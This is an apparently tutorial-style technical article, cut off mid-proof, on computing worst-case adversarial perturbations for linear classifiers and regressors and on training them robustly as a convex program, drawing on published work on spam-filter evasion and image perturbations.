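# Computing worst-case adversarial perturbations and defences for linear predictors

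## Linear predictors, attackers and the min-max problem

A linear predictor is a model that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the products and bases its output on that sum alone. Many spam filters and genetic risk scores take this form. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually a small one, that an attacker picks to make the output as wrong as possible. This raises the questions of how much damage such a change can do to a given predictor and how to choose the weights to keep that damage small. A computer can often find exact answers to both questions quickly for linear predictors, but rarely for neural networks.

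### Score, margin and loss

Let x be the input, a list of d numbers called features. Let w be the weights, one per feature, and let b be a constant offset. The score is w·x + b, where w·x means w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. In regression, where the task is to predict a number, the score is the prediction. In classification with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the predictor outputs the sign of the score. Such a classifier is called a halfspace, because the inputs with a positive score fill one side of a flat boundary. Naive Bayes spam filters, linear support vector machines and logistic regression all produce halfspaces, though they compute the weights differently.

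The margin m of an example is its label times its score, y(w·x + b). A positive margin means the example is classified correctly, and a larger margin means the score must move further to change the predicted label. The number of errors is the number of negative margins, but it is awkward to minimise because each example's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, which is a smoother penalty on the margin. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below that. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is always positive. Regression mostly uses the squared loss, (y − w·x − b)², which penalises a score for being too high as well as too low.

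### What the attacker may change

An attacker replaces x with x + δ. The perturbation set contains every δ that the attacker may use. In most work, it is all δ whose size in some norm is at most a budget ε. A norm measures the length of a vector, and the choice of norm determines which changes count as small.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The standard example is digital images, which often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that a classifier has no good reason to react when every pixel changes by less than that. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length. If two features are map coordinates and the satellite fix may be off by up to ten metres in any direction, the perturbation set is a disc of radius ten metres.

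The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so the attacker has one budget to divide among all features. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, describe a spammer in these terms. The spammer starts from the email that sells best, and every change to it reduces sales. The reduction can differ by feature (deleting the product's name hurts sales more than deleting most other words), which gives a weighted ℓ1 budget.

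A fourth kind of limit counts the features that change. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) allows up to K features to be set to zero, whatever their values were before. Examples are a camera with a few dead pixels and a spam filter whose most telling keywords disappear from next month's spam. The number of changed features is not a norm, but for features that take only the values 0 and 1, limiting it is the same as setting an unweighted ℓ1 budget, because every change has size 1.

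Whatever the set, the new score is (w·x + b) + w·δ. The attacker's entire influence on the score is the single number w·δ. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value this number can take when δ has norm at most 1. For w = (3, −4) the calculation is short:

| Norm that limits δ to 1 | Best δ | w·δ | Dual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1) | 3 + 4 = 7 | ℓ1 |
| ℓ2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 | ℓ2 |
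| ℓ1 | (0, −1) | 4 | ℓ∞ |

The attacker moves every feature as far as allowed under an ℓ∞ limit, but puts the whole change into the feature with the largest absolute weight under an ℓ1 limit. In both cases, changing the limit from 1 to ε multiplies the largest possible change in the prediction by ε.

### Two nested problems

The attacker takes the weights as fixed and, for each example (x, y), solves

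maximise loss(w·(x + δ) + b, y) over all δ in the perturbation set.

The value of this maximum is the robust loss of the example. The defender chooses the weights in the knowledge that the attacker will do this. With n training examples the defender's problem is

minimise over w and b: (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of loss(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b, yᵢ).

This is adversarial training, and the two problems together form the min-max problem. Their order matters because the attacker chooses the perturbations after seeing the weights. Each example has its own δᵢ, so perturbing one example doesn't limit how much the attacker can perturb another.

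If w is again (3, −4) and b = 0, an example x = (1, 0.5) with label +1 has score 3 − 2 = 1, so its margin is 1 and its hinge loss is 0. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 moves x to (0.9, 0.6), which lowers the margin by 0.7, to 0.3. The classification is still correct, but the robust hinge loss is 0.7. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker moves x to (0.8, 0.7), where the margin is −0.4 and the robust hinge loss is 1.4. The example now counts towards the robust error, the share of examples misclassified under at least one allowed perturbation.

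*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) states the training problem in this form for the logistic and squared losses. In both cases, the defender minimises a convex function.

### Convex, tractable, NP-hard

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. A convex program minimises a convex function over a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every local minimum of a convex program is a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a point that is lower than its neighbours but not the lowest overall.

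The defender's problem is convex because the hinge, logistic and squared losses are convex in w and b for any fixed δ, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, whatever the perturbation set. The attacker has to maximise a convex function, which is hard in general. Linear predictors mostly avoid this difficulty because δ affects the loss only through the number w·δ.

*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) calls a problem "tractable" if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists do not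 expect.

Three classes of tractable convex program come up often. A linear program (LP) minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. A second-order cone program (SOCP) also allows constraints that the Euclidean length of one linear expression is at most the value of another. A semidefinite program (SDP) allows constraints that a symmetric matrix, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, has no negative eigenvalues.

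Bertsimas and colleagues used 300 past monthly returns to choose a portfolio of ten assets, trading off expected return against the probability of a loss. The exact problem is NP-hard, and solving eight instances took about 5.2 hours on a laptop. Replacing the probability with a worst case over a set of possible returns turns the problem into an LP or an SOCP, depending on the set. Solving 600 of these took just under ten minutes, and the answers from two of the three sets they tried were close to the exact ones.

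A convex problem can still be hard to solve. Globerson and Roweis considered a variant in which the attacker picks one set of K features and deletes it from every example. The defender's objective is still a maximum of convex functions, but evaluating it requires finding the worst of all the possible sets, and the sum of hinge losses no longer separates into one easy problem per example. They found no efficient method. Trying every set works only when K is tiny, and in their experiments K often had to be around ten.

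### From measurement error to spam to neural networks

The first min-max problems of this kind modelled uncertain data rather than an attacker. In 1997 El Ghaoui and Lebret, in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, studied linear regression where the inputs and targets are unknown but lie within known bounds, as happens with imprecise instruments. They minimised the worst-case residual, the size of the prediction error under the least favourable data, by solving an SOCP, and showed that this takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition, a routine matrix calculation. Their method also amounts to a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises large weights. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) solved a closely related estimation problem in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*. Both papers are early work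 in robust optimisation, a field that grew quickly once fast solvers for convex programs became available.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a naive Bayes filter and a spammer who is penalised for each change to a message. The filters were tested on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spams, with a false alarm penalised ten times as heavily as a missed spam. The plain filter missed 94 spams when the messages were unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A filter that anticipated the spammer's strategy missed 93 and raised no false alarms. When the spammer instead swapped words for synonyms, anticipating the strategy helped less, reducing missed spams from 408 to 164. These results somewhat overstate the strength of the defence, because the simulated spammer had optimised against the original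 filter and did not respond to the new one, as the attacker in the min-max problem would.

Dalvi and colleagues also showed that the spammer's problem is NP-hard when changes can carry arbitrary penalties, because it includes the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit) as a special case. This hardness gave no protection in practice, since an approximate method found the spammer's changes in about half a second per email in the slowest of the three scenarios.

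Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic that this spammer knew the filter's weights. Their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones get through. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and let the attacker add or remove common English words. In more than half of the successful runs, the attacker found a disguise that changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. The median disguise changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the word list, and the median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not begin because no swap of words in the body of the email changed the filter's decision. Even so, keeping the weights secret is a weak defence for a linear filter, at least where the attacker can easily send many test messages.

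Globerson and Roweis wrote the defender's side as a min-max problem over individual examples, using the hinge loss and letting the attacker delete up to K features from each example. They solved it exactly as a quadratic program (a quadratic objective under linear constraints). They ran a synthetic test with 20 features, one far more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from the test data with increasing probability, the error of an ordinary support vector machine rose, while that of the robust classifier stayed roughly level.

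Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is enough to explain why imperceptible changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Many researchers had suspected the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Suppose a linear predictor has d features and its weights have average absolute size m. An attacker who moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmd. No feature changes by more than ε, but the shift grows with d, so in high dimensions many tiny changes add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. This ε is about 64 times the smallest step in an 8-bit image. They defended the choice by arguing that these images are essentially black and white and that people can still read the perturbed versions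 without difficulty.

The "fast gradient sign method" extends the argument to networks by treating the loss as linear near the input and moving each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. The method is exact for logistic regression and approximate for deeper models. It still raised the error of a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, to 89.4% at the same budget.

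Arithmetic shows that a linear predictor in high dimensions can be fragile, but whether near-linearity explains the fragility of *networks* is disputed. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, attributed fragility to classifiers being too inflexible for the difficulty of the task. In their example, images in one class contain a vertical line and are very slightly brighter, while images in the other contain a horizontal line and are very slightly darker. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, but only by adding up the brightness, so a faint change in brightness fools it. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, so fooling it requires a visible change to the image.

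*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the 2014 argument more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. If the strict form of the argument held, an image and its adversarial version should share a region. In the tests they did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result is certainly evidence against the strict form, but a looser version may survive, since a path can cross many boundaries while the function bends only a little at each.

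### Why linear models still matter

Some fields use linear models in practice. Genetics is the clearest case, because a study may have many thousands of genetic markers and only a few hundred subjects, and a flexible model would fit the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues point to polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease, and to the analysis of protein data. The usual tool there is the Lasso, a regression method that sets most weights to zero but needs a tuning parameter, which is hard to choose reliably on small datasets. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget also produces sparse weights, and it comes with a default budget. On genome data from 504 lines of wheat, a model trained with the default budget explained 35% of the variance in the trait, against 38% for a carefully tuned Lasso, with wide and overlapping error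 ranges. Adversarial training is used here to get a stable model from scarce data rather than to defend against an attacker.

Researchers normally test a neural network's robustness with the best attack available, and a stronger attack found later may lower the measured robustness. For a linear predictor with a norm budget, the attack is provably the worst possible, so the robust error is known exactly. This makes linear predictors useful to theorists, who have used them to study whether robustness requires giving up accuracy, and how robustness depends on the number of features and the amount of training data.

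## Computing the attacker's worst case

For a linear predictor and a norm budget, the attacker's problem has a closed-form solution that takes about as long to compute as the score. Limits on feature values complicate the solution slightly, and one kind of budget makes the problem NP-hard.

This section uses one example throughout. The weights are w = (3, −2, 1), the offset is b = 0, the input is x = (1, 0.5, 1) and the label is y = +1. The score is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, which is also the margin. The attacker's budget is ε = 0.4.

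### Why a formula exists

The loss depends on δ only through w·δ. A norm budget that allows δ also allows −δ and every shorter vector in the same direction. So w·δ can take exactly the values from −ε‖w‖* to +ε‖w‖*, which reduces the search over d dimensions to a search over this interval.

A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends, because its graph never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints. For any loss that is convex in the score, the attacker therefore needs to compare the loss only at the lowest and highest reachable scores. The hinge and logistic losses don't require this comparison, because neither increases as the margin grows, so the attacker always wants the smallest possible margin. The smallest margin is also worst for the error count, even though it isn't convex, because if any allowed δ causes a misclassification, the δ that lowers the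 margin most does too. The same perturbation is therefore worst for the hinge loss, the logistic loss and the robust error.

Hölder's inequality gives the ends of the interval. If p and q are at least 1 and 1/p + 1/q = 1, then |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, and for every w some δ makes the two sides equal. The pair p = ∞, q = 1 covers ℓ∞ budgets, p = q = 2 covers ℓ2, and p = 1, q = ∞ covers ℓ1. After the worst attack, the margin is exactly

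y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*.

The fourth case is an ellipsoid, which lets some features, or combinations of features, move further than others. It contains every δ with δᵀA⁻¹δ ≤ ε², where A is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Substituting δ = A^(1/2)u turns the constraint into ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε and the weights into A^(1/2)w, so the margin falls by ε√(wᵀAw). In the table, A is diagonal with entries 1/9, 1 and 1, so the first feature can move only a third as far as the others.

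| Budget | Worst δ | Fall in margin | δ in the example | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −yε sign(w) | ε‖w‖₁ | (−0.4, 0.4, −0.4) | 0.6 |
| ℓ2 | −yε w/‖w‖₂ | ε‖w‖₂ | (−0.32, 0.21, −0.11) | 1.50 |
| ℓ1 | −yε sign(w_j) on the feature j with the largest absolute weight, 0 elsewhere | ε‖w‖∞ | (−0.4, 0, 0) | 1.8 |
| Ellipsoid | −yε Aw/√(wᵀAw) | ε√(wᵀAw) | (−0.05, 0.33, −0.16) | 2.02 |

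Under the ellipsoid the attacker makes the largest change to the second feature, although the first has the larger weight.

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) gives one expression for the worst δ under any norm. For the logistic and hinge losses, it is −yεv, where v is any vector of norm 1 with w·v = ‖w‖*. The first three rows of the table are special cases.

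None of these perturbations depends on x. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) note in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that under ℓ∞ every example of a class therefore receives the same δ, which moves the whole class towards the boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can compute two perturbations, one per label, and reuse them indefinitely.

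For the hinge loss, the worst perturbation is unique if the loss after the attack is positive and no weight is zero (changing a feature with zero weight has no effect). If the loss after the attack is zero, every allowed perturbation is equally good for the attacker, because all of them leave the loss at zero. In the example, the ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin to 0.6, which gives a hinge loss of 0.4, and no other δ in the ℓ∞ ball gives as high a loss. The ℓ2 attack lowers the margin only to 1.50, where the hinge loss is still zero, so by hinge loss alone it is no better than doing nothing.

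### Squared loss

In regression the attacker gains by pushing the prediction away from the target in either direction, so both ends of the interval matter. Let r = w·x + b − y be the residual. The attacker can change it to r + s for any s between −ε‖w‖* and +ε‖w‖*. The square of r + s is largest when s has the same sign as r and the greatest possible size, which gives the robust loss

(|r| + ε‖w‖*)².

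The perturbation is sign(r)·εv, with v as above. When r is zero, both signs give the same loss, so the attacker may choose either. Maurya and colleagues treat this case separately.

Suppose the example is a regression problem with target 1. The prediction is 3, so the residual is 2 and the squared loss is 4. An ℓ∞ attacker raises the prediction to 5.4, which increases the loss to (2 + 2.4)² = 19.36. Using the classification attack here would help the defender, because it would lower the prediction to 0.6 and reduce the loss to 0.16.

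### The smallest change that reaches the boundary

The attacker's problem also has a converse form, which asks for the smallest budget that is enough to change the predicted label. The margin of a correctly classified example reaches zero when ε‖w‖* equals the score's absolute value, so the critical radius is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

In the example, R is 3/6 = 0.5 for ℓ∞, 3/√14 ≈ 0.80 for ℓ2 and 3/3 = 1 for ℓ1. For ℓ2, R is the ordinary distance from a point to a plane. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the perturbation as −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖₂². This step projects x onto the boundary, where the score is exactly zero, so in their experiments they lengthened the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

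R is an exact certificate, meaning a proven bound that cannot be improved. Any δ with norm below R changes the score by less than |w·x + b|, so the sign stays the same. At norm R, the attacker can bring the score to zero. For neural networks, an attack gives only an upper bound on the true radius, and a formal guarantee usually gives only a lower one. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) report that published attacks sometimes drastically overestimate the true radius of a network.

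The robust error at budget ε is the share of test examples that the predictor already gets wrong or whose radius is at most ε. Sorting the radii, one per example, gives this error at every budget. The certificate covers only whether the prediction can change, so a misclassified example can also have a large radius, in which case smaller perturbations leave it misclassified.

Dividing by the dual norm also removes the effect of the arbitrary scale of w and b. Multiplying both by ten multiplies every score by ten but doesn't change any prediction or radius. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the size of the weights is known.

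### More than two classes

A linear classifier with K classes has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it predicts class c. Class k overtakes c when the gap

(w_c − w_k)·x + b_c − b_k

falls to zero. This gap is itself the score of a linear predictor with weights w_c − w_k, so the earlier formula applies directly: the radius for rival k is the gap divided by ‖w_c − w_k‖*. The attacker computes all K − 1 radii and takes the smallest. Nothing more is needed, because at any smaller distance from x class c still beats every rival. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe this geometrically: the inputs assigned to c form a polyhedron, and the attacker looks for its nearest face.

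The nearest rival is not always the class with the second-highest score. Suppose class A has weights (3, −2, 1) and offset 0, so its score is 3. Class B has zero weights and offset, and class C has weights (1, −2, 1) and offset 0.2.

| Rival | Score | Gap to A | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

C has the second-highest score, but an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacker can reach B with a smaller change because A and B differ in all three weights. An ℓ1 attacker needs a smaller change to reach C. These distances determine the robust error exactly. The worst multi-class logistic loss is harder to compute because it depends on all the rival classes together and, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, one perturbation usually can't align with every class's weights.

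### Limits on feature values

Many features have a permitted range. Pixel brightness lies between 0 and 1, for instance, and a word count can't be negative. The perturbation set is then the part of the norm ball that keeps x + δ inside a box, and the best δ depends on x as well as w. x affects the best δ through each feature's room r_i, which is how far feature i can move in the harmful direction before it reaches its limit.

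Suppose that in the example the first feature can't fall below 0.8 and the other two must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker wants to lower the first feature, raise the second and lower the third, and can move them by at most 0.2, 0.5 and 1 respectively.

An ℓ∞ budget limits each feature separately, so the worst-case attack moves each one in its harmful direction by ε or r_i, whichever is smaller. Clipping the unrestricted attack to the box gives exactly this perturbation.

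Under an ℓ2 budget, clipping is no longer optimal because it leaves part of the budget unused. The attacker should move each feature i by the smaller of its limit r_i and t|w_i|, where t is the same for every feature, and raise t until the length of δ reaches ε or every feature reaches its limit. At the optimum, all features still free to move must give the same fall in score per unit of extra squared length, so they move in proportion to |w_i|. The value of t can be found by bisection, or exactly by sorting the values of t at which features hit their limits. In the example, t is about 0.155 and the features move by 0.2, 0.31 and 0.155.

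Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does the most damage by changing the feature with the largest absolute weight until it reaches its limit, then the feature with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. Moving any of the budget to a feature with a smaller weight would reduce the damage. Croce and Hein (2021) derived this greedy rule in *Mind the Box*.

| Budget of 0.4 | Score without value limits | Score with limits, best attack | Score with limits, clipping only |
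|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| ℓ2 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
| ℓ1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Clipping an ℓ1 attack loses half the budget here, because the unrestricted attack puts all 0.4 into the first feature and the limit then cancels 0.2 of it. This matters in practice because ℓ1 budgets are large compared with the range of one feature. For images with pixels between 0 and 1, Croce and Hein list typical budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. An ℓ1 attacker must therefore change at least 12 pixels to use the whole budget. If the original pixel values are uniformly random, each pixel can move by 0.5 on average in a given direction, so one would expect the number of changed pixels to be about twice the budget, and their calculation gives slightly more. Earlier ℓ1 attacks on networks projected onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped, so they could not reach part of the perturbation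 set. Projecting exactly onto the intersection of the ball and the box made the attacks stronger in almost all of Croce and Hein's comparisons.

The smallest change that reaches the boundary can still be computed. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, reduced it to a convex problem with one unknown, which is solved once for each rival class. For all three norms, the running time grows as d log d, the time it takes to sort d features.

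When features have value limits, there may be no change that flips the label. In the example, the most harmful corner of the box is (0.8, 1, 0), where the score is 2.4 − 2 + 0 = 0.4. This is still positive, so no budget is large enough to change the label. Croce and Hein's 2019 attack checks for this case and, when it arises, moves to the corner closest to the boundary. Without limits, the same input had an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5, so an analyst who leaves out real limits on the features can badly understate how robust a predictor is.

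Like value limits, a limit on movement along one direction still leaves a formula for the worst case. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, argue that an attack shouldn't count if it changes what distinguishes the classes, such as by turning a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. They consider two classes that differ only in their means, call the direction from one mean to the other the signal direction, and limit movement along it to a separate amount s, in addition to the ℓ2 budget. If the ordinary ℓ2 attack would move more than s along the signal direction, the attacker moves exactly s along it and uses the remaining length, √(ε² − s²), in the most harmful direction at right angles to it. In the example, if the first feature is the signal and s = 0.1, the score falls to 1.83 instead of 1.50.

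### Changing only a few features

Suppose the attacker may change at most k features, each to any value within its limits. Changing feature i can lower the margin by at most |w_i| r_i, which we call the feature's gain. Gains add up, so the attacker computes all d of them and changes the k features with the largest gains. With the limits above, the gains are 0.6, 1 and 1. An attacker who may change two features therefore changes the second and third, even though the first has the largest weight, and lowers the score to 1.

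The limits must be applied before the features are ranked, since a large weight is of little use on a feature that has no room to change. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) uses the same order for the related task of projecting a perturbation onto this set. It clips every feature first, then keeps the k that matter most.

An attacker who can only delete features, setting them to zero, follows the same procedure with gains y·w_i·x_i, which are 3, −1 and 1 in the example. Deleting the first feature brings the score to 0, and deleting the third as well brings it to −1. Deleting the second would raise the score, so the attacker never does it, even with k = 3.

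The simple rules fail when changes have unequal costs *and* the attacker must make each change completely or not at all. Replacing one word in an email may cost the spammer more than replacing another, and the spammer cannot replace half a word. The attacker then faces the same knapsack problem as the spammer of Dalvi and colleagues. If only one of the conditions holds, a simple rule still works. With equal costs, the attacker makes the k changes with the largest gains, and with divisible changes, the attacker makes changes in decreasing order of gain per unit of cost until the budget runs out.

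Suppose each change in the example moves a feature by 0.8 in the harmful direction, with no limits on feature values. The gains are then 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8. If the costs are 6, 6 and 1 and the budget is 6, the third feature has the best gain per unit of cost. An attacker who changes it first has 5 left, which is too little to change either of the other features, so the score falls only to 2.2. Changing the first feature alone is the best choice and lowers the score to 0.6.

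Although this problem is NP-hard, a defender can still compute the worst case in practice. If the costs are whole numbers, dynamic programming finds the exact answer in a number of steps about equal to d times the budget, which is fast for moderate budgets. The defender can also compute a lower bound on the worst-case score by allowing the attacker to make fractional changes, since this only gives the attacker more options. In the example, the attacker then makes the third change and five sixths of the first, which brings the score to 0.2. Because this bound is positive, the defender knows the prediction is safe without solving the knapsack problem.

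### One gradient step is enough

The fast gradient sign method computes the exact worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation for logistic regression. For a loss L that depends on the margin m, the gradient with respect to x is L′(m)·y·w. The logistic loss always has L′(m) < 0, so the sign of the gradient is −y sign(w), and the step is −yε sign(w), which is the ℓ∞ attack in the first table. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives the same result for linear regression and describes the method as the best ℓ∞ attack on linear models in general.

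The sign method can fail where the gradient of the loss is zero. The squared loss has zero gradient when the residual is exactly zero, although moving the prediction in either direction would raise the loss. The hinge loss has zero gradient for every margin above 1. In the example the margin is 3, so the sign method produces no perturbation, while the formula finds one that raises the loss to 0.4. Using the gradient of the score instead, which is always w, avoids this problem.

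Attacks on networks usually repeat the gradient step many times, projecting back into the perturbation set after each step. Repetition doesn't help against a linear predictor under a norm budget, because the gradient points in the same direction everywhere. With steps of 0.1, an iterated ℓ∞ attack on the example reaches (0.6, 0.9, 0.6) after four steps and returns to that point after every further step and projection, while one full step reaches the same point. Repetition can help when value limits are combined with an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget, provided that each projection is exact, but the rules above give the answer directly.

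The method is guaranteed to be exact only when there are two classes. With more, the gradient of the logistic loss mixes the directions towards all the rival classes, and its sign may match none of them. Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 99.9% when they used the method at ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier for all ten handwritten digits.

In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so the linear formulas become one step in a longer search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the network with its linear approximation at the current input, move to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeat until the label changes. On one network for handwritten digits, the average perturbation was 0.2 times the ℓ2 length of the image, compared with 1.0 times for the fast gradient sign method. Measuring size in ℓ2 puts the sign method at a disadvantage,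 because its step is designed for ℓ∞. Even on the linear example, the sign attack that just reaches the boundary has an ℓ2 length of 0.87, compared with the minimum of 0.80. The comparison also uses a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while the repeated search fits the size to each image.

### Worst case against random noise

People often test a system by adding random noise to its inputs. Linear predictors tend to pass, but this is little evidence that they can withstand an attacker. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each feature moves by +ε or −ε. The resulting changes to the score partly cancel, so the total change has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂, while the worst case is ε‖w‖₁. In the example these are 1.50 and 2.4, which are not far apart, and one random perturbation in eight is the worst case.

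In high dimensions the difference can be very large. A handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels. If all the weights have the same absolute size m, the worst case shifts the score by 784εm, but the standard deviation under coin tosses is only √784 εm = 28εm. The chance of tossing the worst combination is 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴. In general, the ratio of the worst-case shift to the standard deviation is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which lies between 1, when only one weight is nonzero, and √d, when all the weights have the same absolute size.

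For ℓ2 perturbations the factor of √d doesn't depend on how the weights are spread. Fawzi and colleagues bounded how long noise in a uniformly random direction must be to change the label with a given probability. For a probability of 1%, the length is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the distance to the boundary. They also trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. To change the label, an adversarial perturbation needed an average length of 0.08, and random noise needed 0.97. An image's nearest neighbour from the other class was 0.72 away on average, so random noise had to be larger than the change that turns one training image into an image of the other digit.

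*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the √d result to other kinds of noise for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. Some condition like this on the weights is necessary. If only one weight is nonzero, for example, only one feature matters, so ℓ∞ noise doesn't cancel across features.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers a case between random noise and full control, in which the attacker chooses the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as the distance to the boundary, because the projection of w onto the subspace has about √(m/d) of w's length. If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum length. For an image with a million pixel values, a random perturbation would have to be about a thousand times the minimum.

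How fast the worst-case shift grows with the dimension d depends on how the size of the weights changes. The shift is proportional to d if their average size stays the same as features are added, but often it doesn't. If the weights shrink so that ‖w‖₂ stays constant, each is of order 1/√d, and ‖w‖₁ grows only as √d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves the same √d growth for the gradients of many standard network designs before training, and finds experimentally that a dependence on dimension remains after training.

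The ordinary score may grow as well, since extra features can add information. If each of the d features contributes an average of μ to the evidence for the correct class and all weights have size m, the average margin is μmd and the attack removes εmd. Both are proportional to d, so the attack changes the prediction on an example with the average margin only if ε exceeds μ. High dimension is dangerous when each feature is weak, with μ below ε. Adding up many weak features produces an accurate predictor because their random errors average out, but an attack that pushes every feature toward the wrong class doesn't average out.

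Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on inputs with +ε or −ε added at random to every pixel, then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The error rate was 86.2%, only slightly below the 89.4% of a network trained without noise. Training on the attack's perturbations reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

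## Training against the worst case as a convex program

The formula for the worst attack turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimisation. Suppose h is a loss that never increases as the margin grows, such as the hinge or logistic loss. The worst attack lowers every example's margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖*, so the defender's problem becomes

minimise over w and b: (1/n) Σᵢ h(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖*).

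This expression no longer contains the perturbations. Khim and Loh (2019) derive it in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* by moving the maximum inside the loss, a step that doesn't require h to be convex.

Evaluating the objective requires computing n scores, which takes about nd multiplications, and one norm. All the examples share that norm, so accounting for the attacker adds almost no computation.

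In the example from the previous section, with w = (3, −2, 1) and a margin of 3, an ℓ∞ attack leaves a margin of 3 − 6ε, so the robust hinge loss is max(0, 6ε − 2). At ε = 0.4 the attacked margin is 0.6 and the robust loss is 0.4, although the ordinary hinge loss is 0. Ordinary training therefore can't reduce its loss on this example by changing the weights, but adversarial training can, since multiplying w by 5/3 raises the attacked margin to 1 and the robust loss falls to 0.

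Because the norm is inside h, it acts differently from a fixed penalty added to the ordinary loss. In the example, it does not increase the loss until ε exceeds 1/3. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2025) shows that, for smooth losses and small ℓ∞ budgets, the robust loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖₁ times the average steepness of the loss. This steepness depends on how well the predictor fits the data.

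### Two proofs of convexity

One proof fills in the argument sketched earlier, that a maximum of convex functions is convex. Fix an example and write g_δ(w, b) for its loss when the attacker plays δ. The score is linear in w and b, so g_δ is convex if the loss is convex in the score. Let f be the maximum of g_δ over all allowed δ. Take two settings z₁ and z₂ of the weights and offset, and a number λ between 0 and 1. For every δ,

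g_δ(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂) ≤ λg_δ(z₁) + (1 − λ)g_δ(z₂) ≤ λf(z₁) + (1 − λ)f(z₂).

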